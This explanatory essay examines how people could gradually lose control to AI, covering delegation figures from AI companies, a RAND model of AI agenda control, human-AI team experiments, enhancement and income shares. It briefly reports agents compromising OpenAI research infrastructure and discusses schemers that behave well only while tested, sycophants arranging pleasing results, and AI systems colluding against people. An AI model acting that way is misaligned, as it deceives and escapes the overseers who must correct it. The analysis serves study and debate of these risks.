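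In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used to train AI, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence of critical hacking capabilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, and extra work on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

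The company could therefore restrict an important system without stopping this work. But the restrictions were on how it trained new models, and its researchers continued to use agents every day. It also still employed people who knew how to reorganise the work, while a society that had left such work to machines for a generation might have none.

### Why better software has not displaced people so far

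AI Impacts raises an objection to its own argument. People do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions to carry out their wishes. For example, a route planner chooses turns better than most drivers could, but drivers still choose the destination.

Drivers stay in control because they choose the destination and can tell whether they have reached it. Neither condition would clearly hold in the scenario. People who let a machine choose the means often let it choose the goal too, and the results of a pension system or a foreign policy can take decades to appear. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares people who train machines much smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. He could not tell from interviews, references or trial periods which applicants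 wanted to serve his interests and which just knew how to seem reasonable.

Older software also left people in charge because it did only part of the work, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. When earlier machines took over one task, people moved to more complex ones. If AI could do those too, people would have no tasks left to move to.

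The objection therefore works against the claim that a machine gains power over people just by being better at a task, but it is much weaker against the full scenario, in which machines are better at every task. It is still a fair reminder that the argument goes well beyond experience, since no known society has lost control to its own useful software.

### Laws and customs that reserve posts for people

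Many important posts are open only to people. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and voters elect people to parliament. Such rules could slow automation or even remove the pressure to automate. In Growiec's example, no rival could automate the chief executive's five hours if every competing firm had to let a human chief executive make the final decisions. The pressure would return only if the firm had to compete with companies in countries without the rule.

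A law about who holds a post is easier to write than one about who really decides. A human director could satisfy the first kind of law and still approve everything a machine recommends.

Companies might also persuade governments to abolish the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. These firms may not succeed. Doctors and lawyers have kept legal monopolies over much of their work for generations, although many businesses would profit from ending them. But those professions are rich and well organised, and their members still do work that society needs.

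### Would people resist?

Many people might also refuse to cooperate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disempowerment without much opposition. He makes the same criticism of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI that build up until society collapses. He finds that the feedback loops in both scenarios only make things worse. He expects other loops to slow or reverse the process, because people notice what is happening, form opinions and organise.

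Even mistaken expectations can change events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks fear of superhuman AI could likewise cause an upheaval before such AI exists, and that the upheaval could redirect or prevent its development. He calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, when AI itself would cross some decisive threshold.

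He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and union action by Hollywood writers who demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

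These examples show that people will probably resist, but they are weaker evidence about whether resistance will work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works by withholding labour that an employer needs, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that unions lose this leverage once AI can replace their members. Workers would have the most power early on, when the loss of control still seemed remote and few people would strike over it.

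Jedlička's stronger point is that countries differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum and expect disempowerment to be global. The European Union has comparatively strict AI laws and China has binding rules, while the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Countries will therefore probably hand over decisions at different speeds. The slower ones might fall behind economically, but many countries are much poorer than the United States and still govern themselves. Military competition is harder to withstand, since a country that falls too far behind its rivals may lose the power to keep its own rules.

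Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed, and he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and says his framework is not a complete predictive model. His critique gives good reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly and everywhere at once, but it leaves open how likely they are to lose it.

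### How far has delegation gone by late 2026?

AI can do a lot of work without holding much authority, just as a builder may lay every brick of a house while the owner makes all the important choices. A small amount of work can also carry a lot of authority, as when a surveyor settles where the house stands by writing a single page. Most available figures on AI measure work rather than authority.

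AI companies publish some of the most detailed figures. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

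By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

Under this definition of "leads", a person still sets the task and supervises, but the figure does not measure how closely. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked all their actions, and one of the monitoring systems passed about 50 cases a week to people.

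OpenAI's figures also show a rapid increase in how long its agents run. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the working time of the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems.

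OpenAI adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that its agents produce. That is weak evidence about who holds authority, because an important decision, such as cancelling a project, can take less text than the code for one experiment.

The Claude Code study, which covered roughly 235,000 users in many occupations, comes closer to measuring authority. Anthropic had a model identify the meaningful decisions in each session and separate those about planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) from those about execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

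These averages give equal weight to trivial and crucial choices. Decisions about execution can also shape later plans. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out which of her warehouses is least efficient. The agent decides how to measure efficiency, and its choice may determine which warehouse she closes. The study also covers only sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 in which a person and Claude took turns. Anthropic says the excluded use is a substantial share of all activity, and people probably delegate most there.

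Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI, which have a commercial interest in showing that it does a lot of work and a political interest in showing that people remain in charge. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly tests of what AI can do, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research in practice. They propose measures that would help show, among other things, whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace with it. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the companies' claims. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*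 that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'.

OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher that it hopes to have by March 2028, would transfer authority to AI as well as work. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

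## Could people keep up by checking the machines or by enhancing themselves?

A government could let machines prepare all its decisions and still require a person to approve each one. Whether that would keep people in control depends on what the approver can see and do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires people to be able to choose goals and change them later. They also need a working loop of observation, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit their own.

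The power to veto a machine's decisions gives a person very little ability to check them. An approver who has only the machine's reports cannot check those reports against observations of her own. If she has to review forty decisions an hour, she has ninety seconds for each.

Some loss of detailed control is harmless. A driver who follows a route planner, for example, still chooses the destination. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) adds that a driverless taxi has to choose its own actions because no passenger could specify them all in advance and there is sometimes no time to consult anyone. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Supervision could therefore work if people kept control of the decisions that matter most to them.

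### Keeping the vote and losing the decision

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, have modelled how a group of people can lose that higher level of control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

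Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people. They identify three ways AI can reduce human influence.

The simplest is disenfranchisement, in which an institution removes people from a decision by automating it. If the committee of five hands its routine cases to software and keeps only three members for the rest, no member decides the routine cases, and two members can decide the others, which used to take three.

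In AI enfranchisement, machines join the group that makes decisions. Suppose the committee keeps its five human members and adds four AI systems, so a majority is now five votes out of nine. If the systems are copies of one another and always vote alike, they need only one person's support to win, while the people can win without them only if all five agree.

In agenda control, the AI has no vote but shapes the options that people see. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he explains that the loss would be practically invisible because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

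A standard result in social choice theory shows that an agenda-setter can be powerful even without hiding anything. Suppose three ministers must choose one project, and they rank the options like this:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Railway | Port | Power station |
| B | Port | Power station | Railway |
| C | Power station | Railway | Port |

Two of the three ministers prefer the railway to the port, two prefer the port to the power station, and two prefer the power station to the railway. If they vote on one pair and then put the winner against the remaining option, whichever option enters last will win. An AI secretary that set the order of the votes could therefore choose the project even though the ministers saw every option and voted freely, and counting the human votes would not reveal its influence.

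In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. People can still hold power in that state. For example, a club that requires unanimity for every decision has only one minimal coalition, its entire membership. The danger arises when the coalition contains few people or none. Boudreaux thinks such a state could be irreversible, partly because the machines would have to decide to give power back.

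He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret because it would fall if supervisors stopped paying attention or if the machine stopped making mistakes. An institution could tell these apart by planting errors in the machine's recommendations, as airports do when they show security staff fake images of weapons. This works only if somebody knows for certain that the planted recommendations are bad.

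### The child and the manager

Even a supervisor with plenty of time and every option in front of her has to judge what the machine proposes. She is like the eight-year-old heir in Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, who must choose a manager for his company. Cotra divides the applicants into three types: saints, who want to look after his long-term interests; sycophants, who do whatever pleases him now or satisfies the letter of his instructions; and schemers, who want the company's wealth for their own purposes.

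The child could ask the applicants to explain their strategies, but he does not know which strategies are good. If he showed them how he would run the company and hired the best imitator, the new manager would act like an eight-year-old and ruin it. If he gave several applicants a trial and kept the one whose results he liked most, he could end up with a sycophant who arranged pleasing results or a schemer who behaved well only until the trial ended.

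Cotra is mainly worried about training a machine that has the wrong goals. But her analogy also applies to the strict form of the scenario, which is like the child hiring a saint. He still cannot confirm that the manager is a saint, or tell which of the saint's decisions he should reverse. He will do well because he was lucky in his choice of manager, but he has no more control than if he had hired a schemer.

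The analogy exaggerates people's weakness in some ways. The child is alone and must make one very important appointment, whereas a society can try machines in thousands of smaller roles and pool what it learns. Holden Karnofsky, who published Cotra's essay on his blog Cold Takes, uses the same analogy in another post there, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He agrees that very capable systems could be hard to test, but rejects the conclusion that people are doomed if transformative AI comes soon.

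Cotra later described the choice in more practical terms in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. AI developers make slower progress if they check everything their systems do, but if they stop checking, they may give the systems the power to take over. Competition would push them towards checking less.

### Experiments on people who supervise machines

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which a person and an AI system worked on the same task. The AI systems were primitive by the standards of 2026, but in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which is the arrangement that supporters of human oversight usually have in mind.

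To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary, adjusted slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

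Two experiments in the collection, which used the same design, show how this happens. In one, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and people using the AI were right 69 per cent of the time. When participants overruled the AI, they therefore introduced about four more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected. In the other experiment, which involved classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

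A supervisor whose skill stays the same can also start to do more harm than good as the machine she checks improves. Suppose she catches 80 per cent of the machine's bad decisions and replaces each with a good one, but rejects 5 per cent of its good decisions and replaces each with a bad one. Her effect on 1,000 decisions depends on how often the machine is wrong.

| Machine's error rate | Bad decisions she catches | Good decisions she rejects | Net effect of supervision |
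|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 120 fewer bad decisions |
| 5 per cent | 40 of 50 | 48 of 950 | 8 more bad decisions |
| 1 per cent | 8 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 42 more bad decisions |

If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of good decisions she rejects, supervision helps only when

*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

With these figures, she does more harm than good once the machine's error rate falls below about 6 per cent. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not. If one of the eight errors she catches would have started a war, catching it outweighs fifty slightly worse decisions about road repairs. This is a reason to give people a veto over a few dangerous decisions rather than have them review everything.

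Newer evidence points the same way. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examines experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. But splitting a task helps most when each partner is better at some part of it, and in this scenario people are not better at any part.

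Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. The tasks also had a measurable right answer or quality score, so the results can't show what people add when the dispute is about goals. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that combining people and AI may still be preferable, despite some loss of accuracy, where full automation would be unsafe or the AI does not share human values.

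### Trusting machines too much and too little

People lose accuracy both by following bad advice and by rejecting good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose assistant was deliberately imperfect.

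The recruiters' behaviour is reasonable up to a point. Somebody who has checked a hundred answers and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one as thoroughly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists this kind of declining vigilance among the ways that collaboration with AI fails, along with people interfering where the AI is already better and failing to interfere when it meets an unfamiliar case. As the AI improves, its rare failures become harder to catch because the people checking it get less practice at spotting them.

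Accurate AI could also reduce the knowledge that supervisors rely on. In a theoretical model by MIT researchers, people who can get good answers from AI put less effort into learning. That effort also adds to the knowledge people share, so shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet measured such a decline across a whole society.

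*Who's in Charge?*, a study Anthropic published in January 2026, searched about 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to do this, though the rate was higher when users discussed relationships and other personal matters. The study measured the potential for harm, not actual harm. Most troubling for supervision, users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for such harm, so companies that train or select AI by how much customers like it could make the problem worse. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

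### The human partner in chess

Chess players have tested partnership with machines for longer than almost anyone else. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), Kasparov then proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player had a computer as a partner. He and Veselin Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, in 1998. The format was meant to prove that a person guiding a computer was stronger than either alone.

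Players called these partnerships centaurs. According to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the human partner rarely added their own judgment about chess and usually just decided which program to follow when several disagreed. Later the best programs became so strong that this no longer made sense. Choosing between programs became useful again when new ones appeared that worked on quite different principles, but by then another program could make the choice.

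Some players still see a human role in correspondence chess, where games are slow enough to allow long research. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that people still do some of the work when they investigate openings with programs. It makes this argument while praising a database of correspondence games, and it does not compare people using programs with programs working alone.

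Chess suits machines unusually well because it has fixed rules and a clear result, and politics has neither. But the history of chess shows that people can go from doing a task to choosing between machines that do it, and then lose that job as well.

### Directing experts nobody can match

One objection is that people already direct experts whose work they could not do themselves. A patient who knows nothing about surgery decides whether to have an operation, and voters who could not design a tax system vote out governments whose taxes they hate. Greater ability alone does not give surgeons control over their patients or generals control over their countries.

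The patient relies on more than her signature on the consent form. She can ask another surgeon for a second opinion. Hospitals publish survival rates. If the surgeon is negligent, a court can award damages and a regulator can end his career. Each of these safeguards has some equivalent for machines, but the equivalents are harder to rely on once machines outperform everyone.

A second opinion is less useful when both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Two checkers who each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 per cent if their mistakes are always the same. Vaccaro and colleagues relied on this kind of check in 2026. AI agents searched for, screened and read the papers, reducing 15,495 records to 420 papers. The researchers reviewed only 30 papers at each stage and used an AI from a different family of models to check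 a larger sample. The two AI systems largely agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

Cotra reports a deeper disagreement about whether machines could police one another. Optimists think developers could reward AI systems for exposing one another's misconduct. Pessimists expect that systems with their own goals would eventually gain more by cooperating with one another than by helping people. Even honest machines could disagree about policy. A minister given conflicting recommendations would then have to ask a third machine or choose between arguments she could not assess.

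Visible results are a better safeguard because people can judge them without knowing how they were achieved. A patient can tell that she can walk again without understanding the surgery. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments collected in 2024 made people look worse than they are, because most gave participants no way to learn how reliable the AI was. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

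When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that combinations of people and AI did best, compared with the better partner alone, when participants received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers. These combinations beat the better partner by about 0.3, though the uncertainty range included no gain. When participants received explanations but not the correct answers, the combinations fell short by 0.31. None of the experiments deliberately varied whether participants received the answers, so something else might explain the difference.

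This is encouraging for supervision in medicine or warehouse management, where results arrive quickly, but much less so for pensions or foreign policy. Berger and colleagues stress that people learn well from accurate, timely feedback and badly from noisy or late feedback. Learning would also not necessarily make people better at judging when to overrule the machine. In the three experiments where Berger and colleagues could follow participants from task to task, people learned to side with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. If the AI were always better, people who learned this way would stop overruling it.

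Sanctions may not deter a machine. A surgeon fears losing his licence because he wants his income and reputation, but a machine may not be motivated by either. The company that supplies it is, and a court could fine the company or a customer could switch to a rival's machine. That gives people real influence over suppliers as long as somebody can show that the machine was at fault. People would still depend on a machine to do the job, just as a patient who changes surgeons still depends on a surgeon.

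The reply therefore works for outcomes that people can see and care about. Citizens would notice a power cut even if they did not understand the machine's energy policy. The reply is weak where harm is slow or hidden, or where nobody can say how much better another decision would have been.

### Buying greater ability

The child in Cotra's analogy will grow up and may then understand the company well enough to judge its manager, if the company still exists. The adults he represents will not become more able just by growing older, but human enhancement might make them so. If supervision fails because people are less able than the machines, enhancement might therefore repair it.

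Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz treat enhancement mainly as a danger. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, Korinek describes both people and intelligent machines as agents that pursue goals, consume resources and contribute labour. The scenario begins with the wealthiest people buying the latest technology and acquiring superhuman intelligence. Until now, money has bought the rich better schools and tutors, but not minds many times more powerful than other people's.

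Greater intelligence would then make the people who bought it more productive and so richer, which would let them buy the next improvement. Suppose each improvement costs £1 million and raises a person's earnings by half. Someone who earns £2 million a year can buy one every year and, after ten, will earn about 58 times as much as before, while someone on £40,000 cannot afford the first. Even the rich might feel unable to stop, because anyone who skipped an improvement would fall behind rivals who bought it.

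By the end of this process, enhanced people are orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else, so Korinek regards them as effectively another species. The Darden article compares this with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that wealthy elites will re-engineer their brains and bodies while the rest become a "useless class".

The scenario assumes that enhancement stays expensive, but it might become cheap. Mobile phones began as a luxury, and within a few decades most people in the world had one. Cheap enhancement would narrow the gap between people, though those who bought later might always be using an older version. Governments could spread it faster by paying for access, as they do with schooling and vaccines. Korinek and Stiglitz think that taxes can compensate people whom technology makes poorer, but money alone would not enable unenhanced people to judge what enhanced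 people were doing.

### Implants, genes and emulated brains

The technology for this does not exist yet. In 2026 brain-computer interfaces are still mainly medical devices for people with serious disabilities. Electrodes record brain activity, and software translates it into cursor movements or words. In a trial published in 2023, a woman with motor neurone disease who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute this way, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. This was a large gain for her, but it restored only part of an ability she had lost. No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at running a company or weighing a policy.

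A faster connection between brain and machine would not obviously help people keep up either. A supervisor who could send her approval straight from her brain would save the second it takes to press a button. She would still need to understand what she was approving, and her brain would do that no faster than before.

Genetic methods could in theory improve the brain itself. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation might choose embryos with genes associated with intelligence, or doctors might one day edit those genes. But the benefit would take a generation to arrive. A child born in 2028 would be 14 in 2042, the year by which researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving. She would be unlikely to be ready to run a ministry before the 2050s. Each further round of selection would take another generation, unless scientists found a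 way to shorten the cycle.

The general difficulty is that enhancement would be chasing something that moves. Suppose machines double in some relevant ability every *T* years and an enhancement multiplies people's ability by *k*. The enhancement then keeps people level for only

*T* × log₂ *k*

years longer than they would otherwise have stayed level. If machines double every two years, making people four times as able buys four years. No single scale measures ability in this way, and machines may stop improving so fast. But to keep up permanently, people would have to improve at the same rate as the machines, which a one-off change to the brain cannot achieve.

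Brain emulation would avoid that limit. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings in software. The resulting mind might think like the original person but be able to copy itself and run on faster computers as they became available. That looks very distant. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone does not show how each connection behaves.

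Emulation also would not help most people keep control. The original person would have to supervise a copy that thought much faster than they did. If only a few people could afford to copy themselves, their emulations might run the economy in place of the machines, and the public would still not be in charge.

### Merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with the machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that during the 2030s microscopic robots will connect the human brain to computers in the cloud, and that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. People would then use the machines' abilities as part of their own thinking and would no longer have to supervise the machines from outside.

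Suppose he is right, and the artificial part of somebody's mind does almost all of her thinking. If her biological brain still had to approve each conclusion, it would slow down the rest of her, just as a human chief executive slows down an automated firm. She could avoid the delay by letting the artificial part reach conclusions without approval, but then she would again be delegating, this time to part of her own mind instead of a separate machine.

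Whether control by such a mind would count as human control depends on what makes a mind human. One answer is continuity. If the change were gradual and she remembered her earlier life, she might reasonably say she had grown, as a child grows into an adult with very different opinions. A critic could reply that people might also lose control gradually, without noticing. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them, but allow the two to overlap. On that view, a memory aid or a fast calculator would leave her in control, however much work it did. If the artificial part had begun to choose her goals, it would matter a great deal who had designed it and whether she could still reject its suggestions.

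One test of a person's control over an AI she has merged with is whether she could disconnect or change it after thinking the matter over without its help. But after relying on it for decades, she might be unable to think that decision through alone. Even if merging worked, it would leave out anyone who refused it or could not afford it.

### The best case for enhancement

Enhancement might help people keep up even if they couldn't match machines at everything, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a computer can check that two large primes give a certain product almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the primes from the product can be practically impossible. If good policies were even slightly like this, moderately enhanced people might be able to recognise a good proposal that they could never have devised.

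The experiments on human-AI teams give this some support. Adding a person improved the result when people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened it when they were not. So a modest gain in ability could be very valuable in any field where people had only just fallen behind. AI could also speed up the development of enhancements. If it compressed decades of neuroscience into a few years, the slow progress of today's implants would be a poor guide to future progress. People would have to trust machines to design changes to their own brains, but they could start with small changes and study the results before going further.

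Enhanced people would also start with human attachments and a human understanding of pain, which developers cannot be sure of giving to a machine. Ability does not guarantee goodwill, and an enhanced elite might still want status and power. But members of an enhanced parliament who had unenhanced relatives among their constituents would at least have reasons to care what happened to unenhanced people.

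This case depends on verification being easy in the fields that matter, but national policy is often hard to verify because its results take so long to appear. Greater intelligence would help people find flaws in a proposal, but it would not make the results appear sooner. Enhancement also takes time to develop and spread, so its benefits would depend on people keeping enough control in the meantime to decide how fast machines took over decisions.

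## Who earns the income when machines do all the work, and can redistribution repair it?

People who could neither check the machines nor keep up with them might still live well if they received enough of what the machines produced. Most households now live on wages, or on pensions and benefits partly funded by other people's wages. If machines could do all the work, people would need either an income that did not depend on work or some reason for employers to keep hiring humans.

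In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use a deliberately simple model to work out how income would be distributed and which policies would change that distribution.

### How the model divides income

In the model, all production takes physical capital and cognitive input. Physical capital means buildings and equipment, including robots and computing hardware. Cognitive input is the thinking that directs them, and it comes from people, AI software or both. The model has two formulas, in which ^ means "to the power of":

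*Y* = (α*K*^θ + (1 − α)*S*^θ)^(1/θ)

*S* = (β*H*^ω + (1 − β)*AI*^ω)^(1/ω)

*Y* is output, *K* is physical capital and *S* is total cognitive input. *H* is cognitive work by people, and *AI* is work by AI software. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. A higher α gives capital more weight relative to cognitive input, and a higher β gives people more weight relative to AI.

The other two symbols, θ and ω, set how easily one input can replace another. A negative value means the inputs are complements, so a shortage of either limits production however much there is of the other. A value between 0 and 1 means they are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Growiec and colleagues always make θ negative because instructions cannot replace the machinery that carries them out. They make ω negative while AI is a tool that needs a person, and positive once transformative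 AI arrives.

If people and AI are each paid according to what they add, people's share of cognitive income is

β*H*^ω / (β*H*^ω + (1 − β)*AI*^ω)

To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the weights are equal, human input is 1 and AI input is 100. If ω is −1, AI counts for 1/100 in this formula, and people earn 1/1.01 of cognitive income, or about 99 per cent, because more AI is nearly useless without more people. If ω is 0.5, AI counts for the square root of 100, which is 10, and people earn 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If AI input then grows to 10,000, their share falls to about 1 per cent.

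More AI can therefore make people almost the only earners or almost irrelevant, depending on whether it still needs them.

### Why the owners of hardware end up with the income

Growiec and colleagues expect the companies that own the AI software to collect the income workers lose, but only for a while. Software is easy to copy, whereas somebody has to build each robot and data centre. Once good software is plentiful, another copy adds little without a machine to run it on. Hardware then limits production, as human thinking did before, and its owners collect the income. In the long run, physical capital's share of income tends to one, while the shares of people and AI software tend to zero.

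Another illustration shows what this depends on by keeping the weights equal and human input at 1, and setting θ to −1 and ω to 0.5.

| Capital | AI input | Capital's share | AI software's share | People's share | People's total pay (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 30 | 100 | 50% | 45% | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.02 |

A falling labour share can come with either rising or ruinously low wages. If capital grows as fast as cognitive input, people's share of income shrinks, but the economy grows about thirtyfold, so their pay rises more than fivefold. If capital does not grow at all, their pay almost disappears.

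The table also shows a weakness in the paper's conclusion. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run. If the rates were exactly equal, capital's share would stay constant below one under the first formula, and the software's owners would keep earning the rest. Capital's share reaches one only if cognitive input outgrows hardware indefinitely. The model also leaves out market power. A company with the only good AI system might charge high prices for it long after copies became cheap to make. Both points affect how the owners of hardware and software divide the income, but neither helps workers.

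The shift matters because capital is distributed much less equally than the ability to work. One person can own any number of factories but can do only one person's work. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, gives American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the coefficient for income could reach, say, 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

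Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital's share of income would get close to 100 per cent. The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless governments redistribute it or a disaster destroys it. Albrecht points out that investors add capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI equipment loses value quickly because rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete. If it loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent on top, it has to earn 33 per cent a year, however much of it already exists. If returns fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with a share of 70 or 80 per cent.

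That is a good reason to doubt the extreme result. But a capital share of 70 per cent would leave workers 30 per cent of income, a little over half the share American workers receive now.

### Could people still earn wages?

Wages could survive if machines never learn some essential task. If machines could build every part of a house except the roof, the number of new houses would depend on the number of roofers, and builders would compete to hire them. Growiec and colleagues find that if some essential tasks need people, workers move into those tasks, become scarce and keep a substantial share of income. Trammell and Patel accept this and add that labour's share might even rise.

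This objection is about whether the scenario will happen, since machines that did everything better would also build better roofs. A law could still keep roofers' wages high by reserving roofing for people. Home buyers would then pay for the roofers' income, much as if the government had taxed houses to support them.

People may also prefer to get some services from other people. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, includes this preference in a model of an economy where machines can do any work given enough computing power. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, live performance and crafts are probably supplementary, and machines might never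 take them over because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere.

That could preserve many familiar jobs, but in Restrepo's model it cannot keep wages growing with the economy. If a waiter's wage rose above the cost of the compute that could replace him, restaurants would automate his job. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for a machine's lack of a human touch, and asks whether anybody would deny a sick child the best medical care because a machine provided it.

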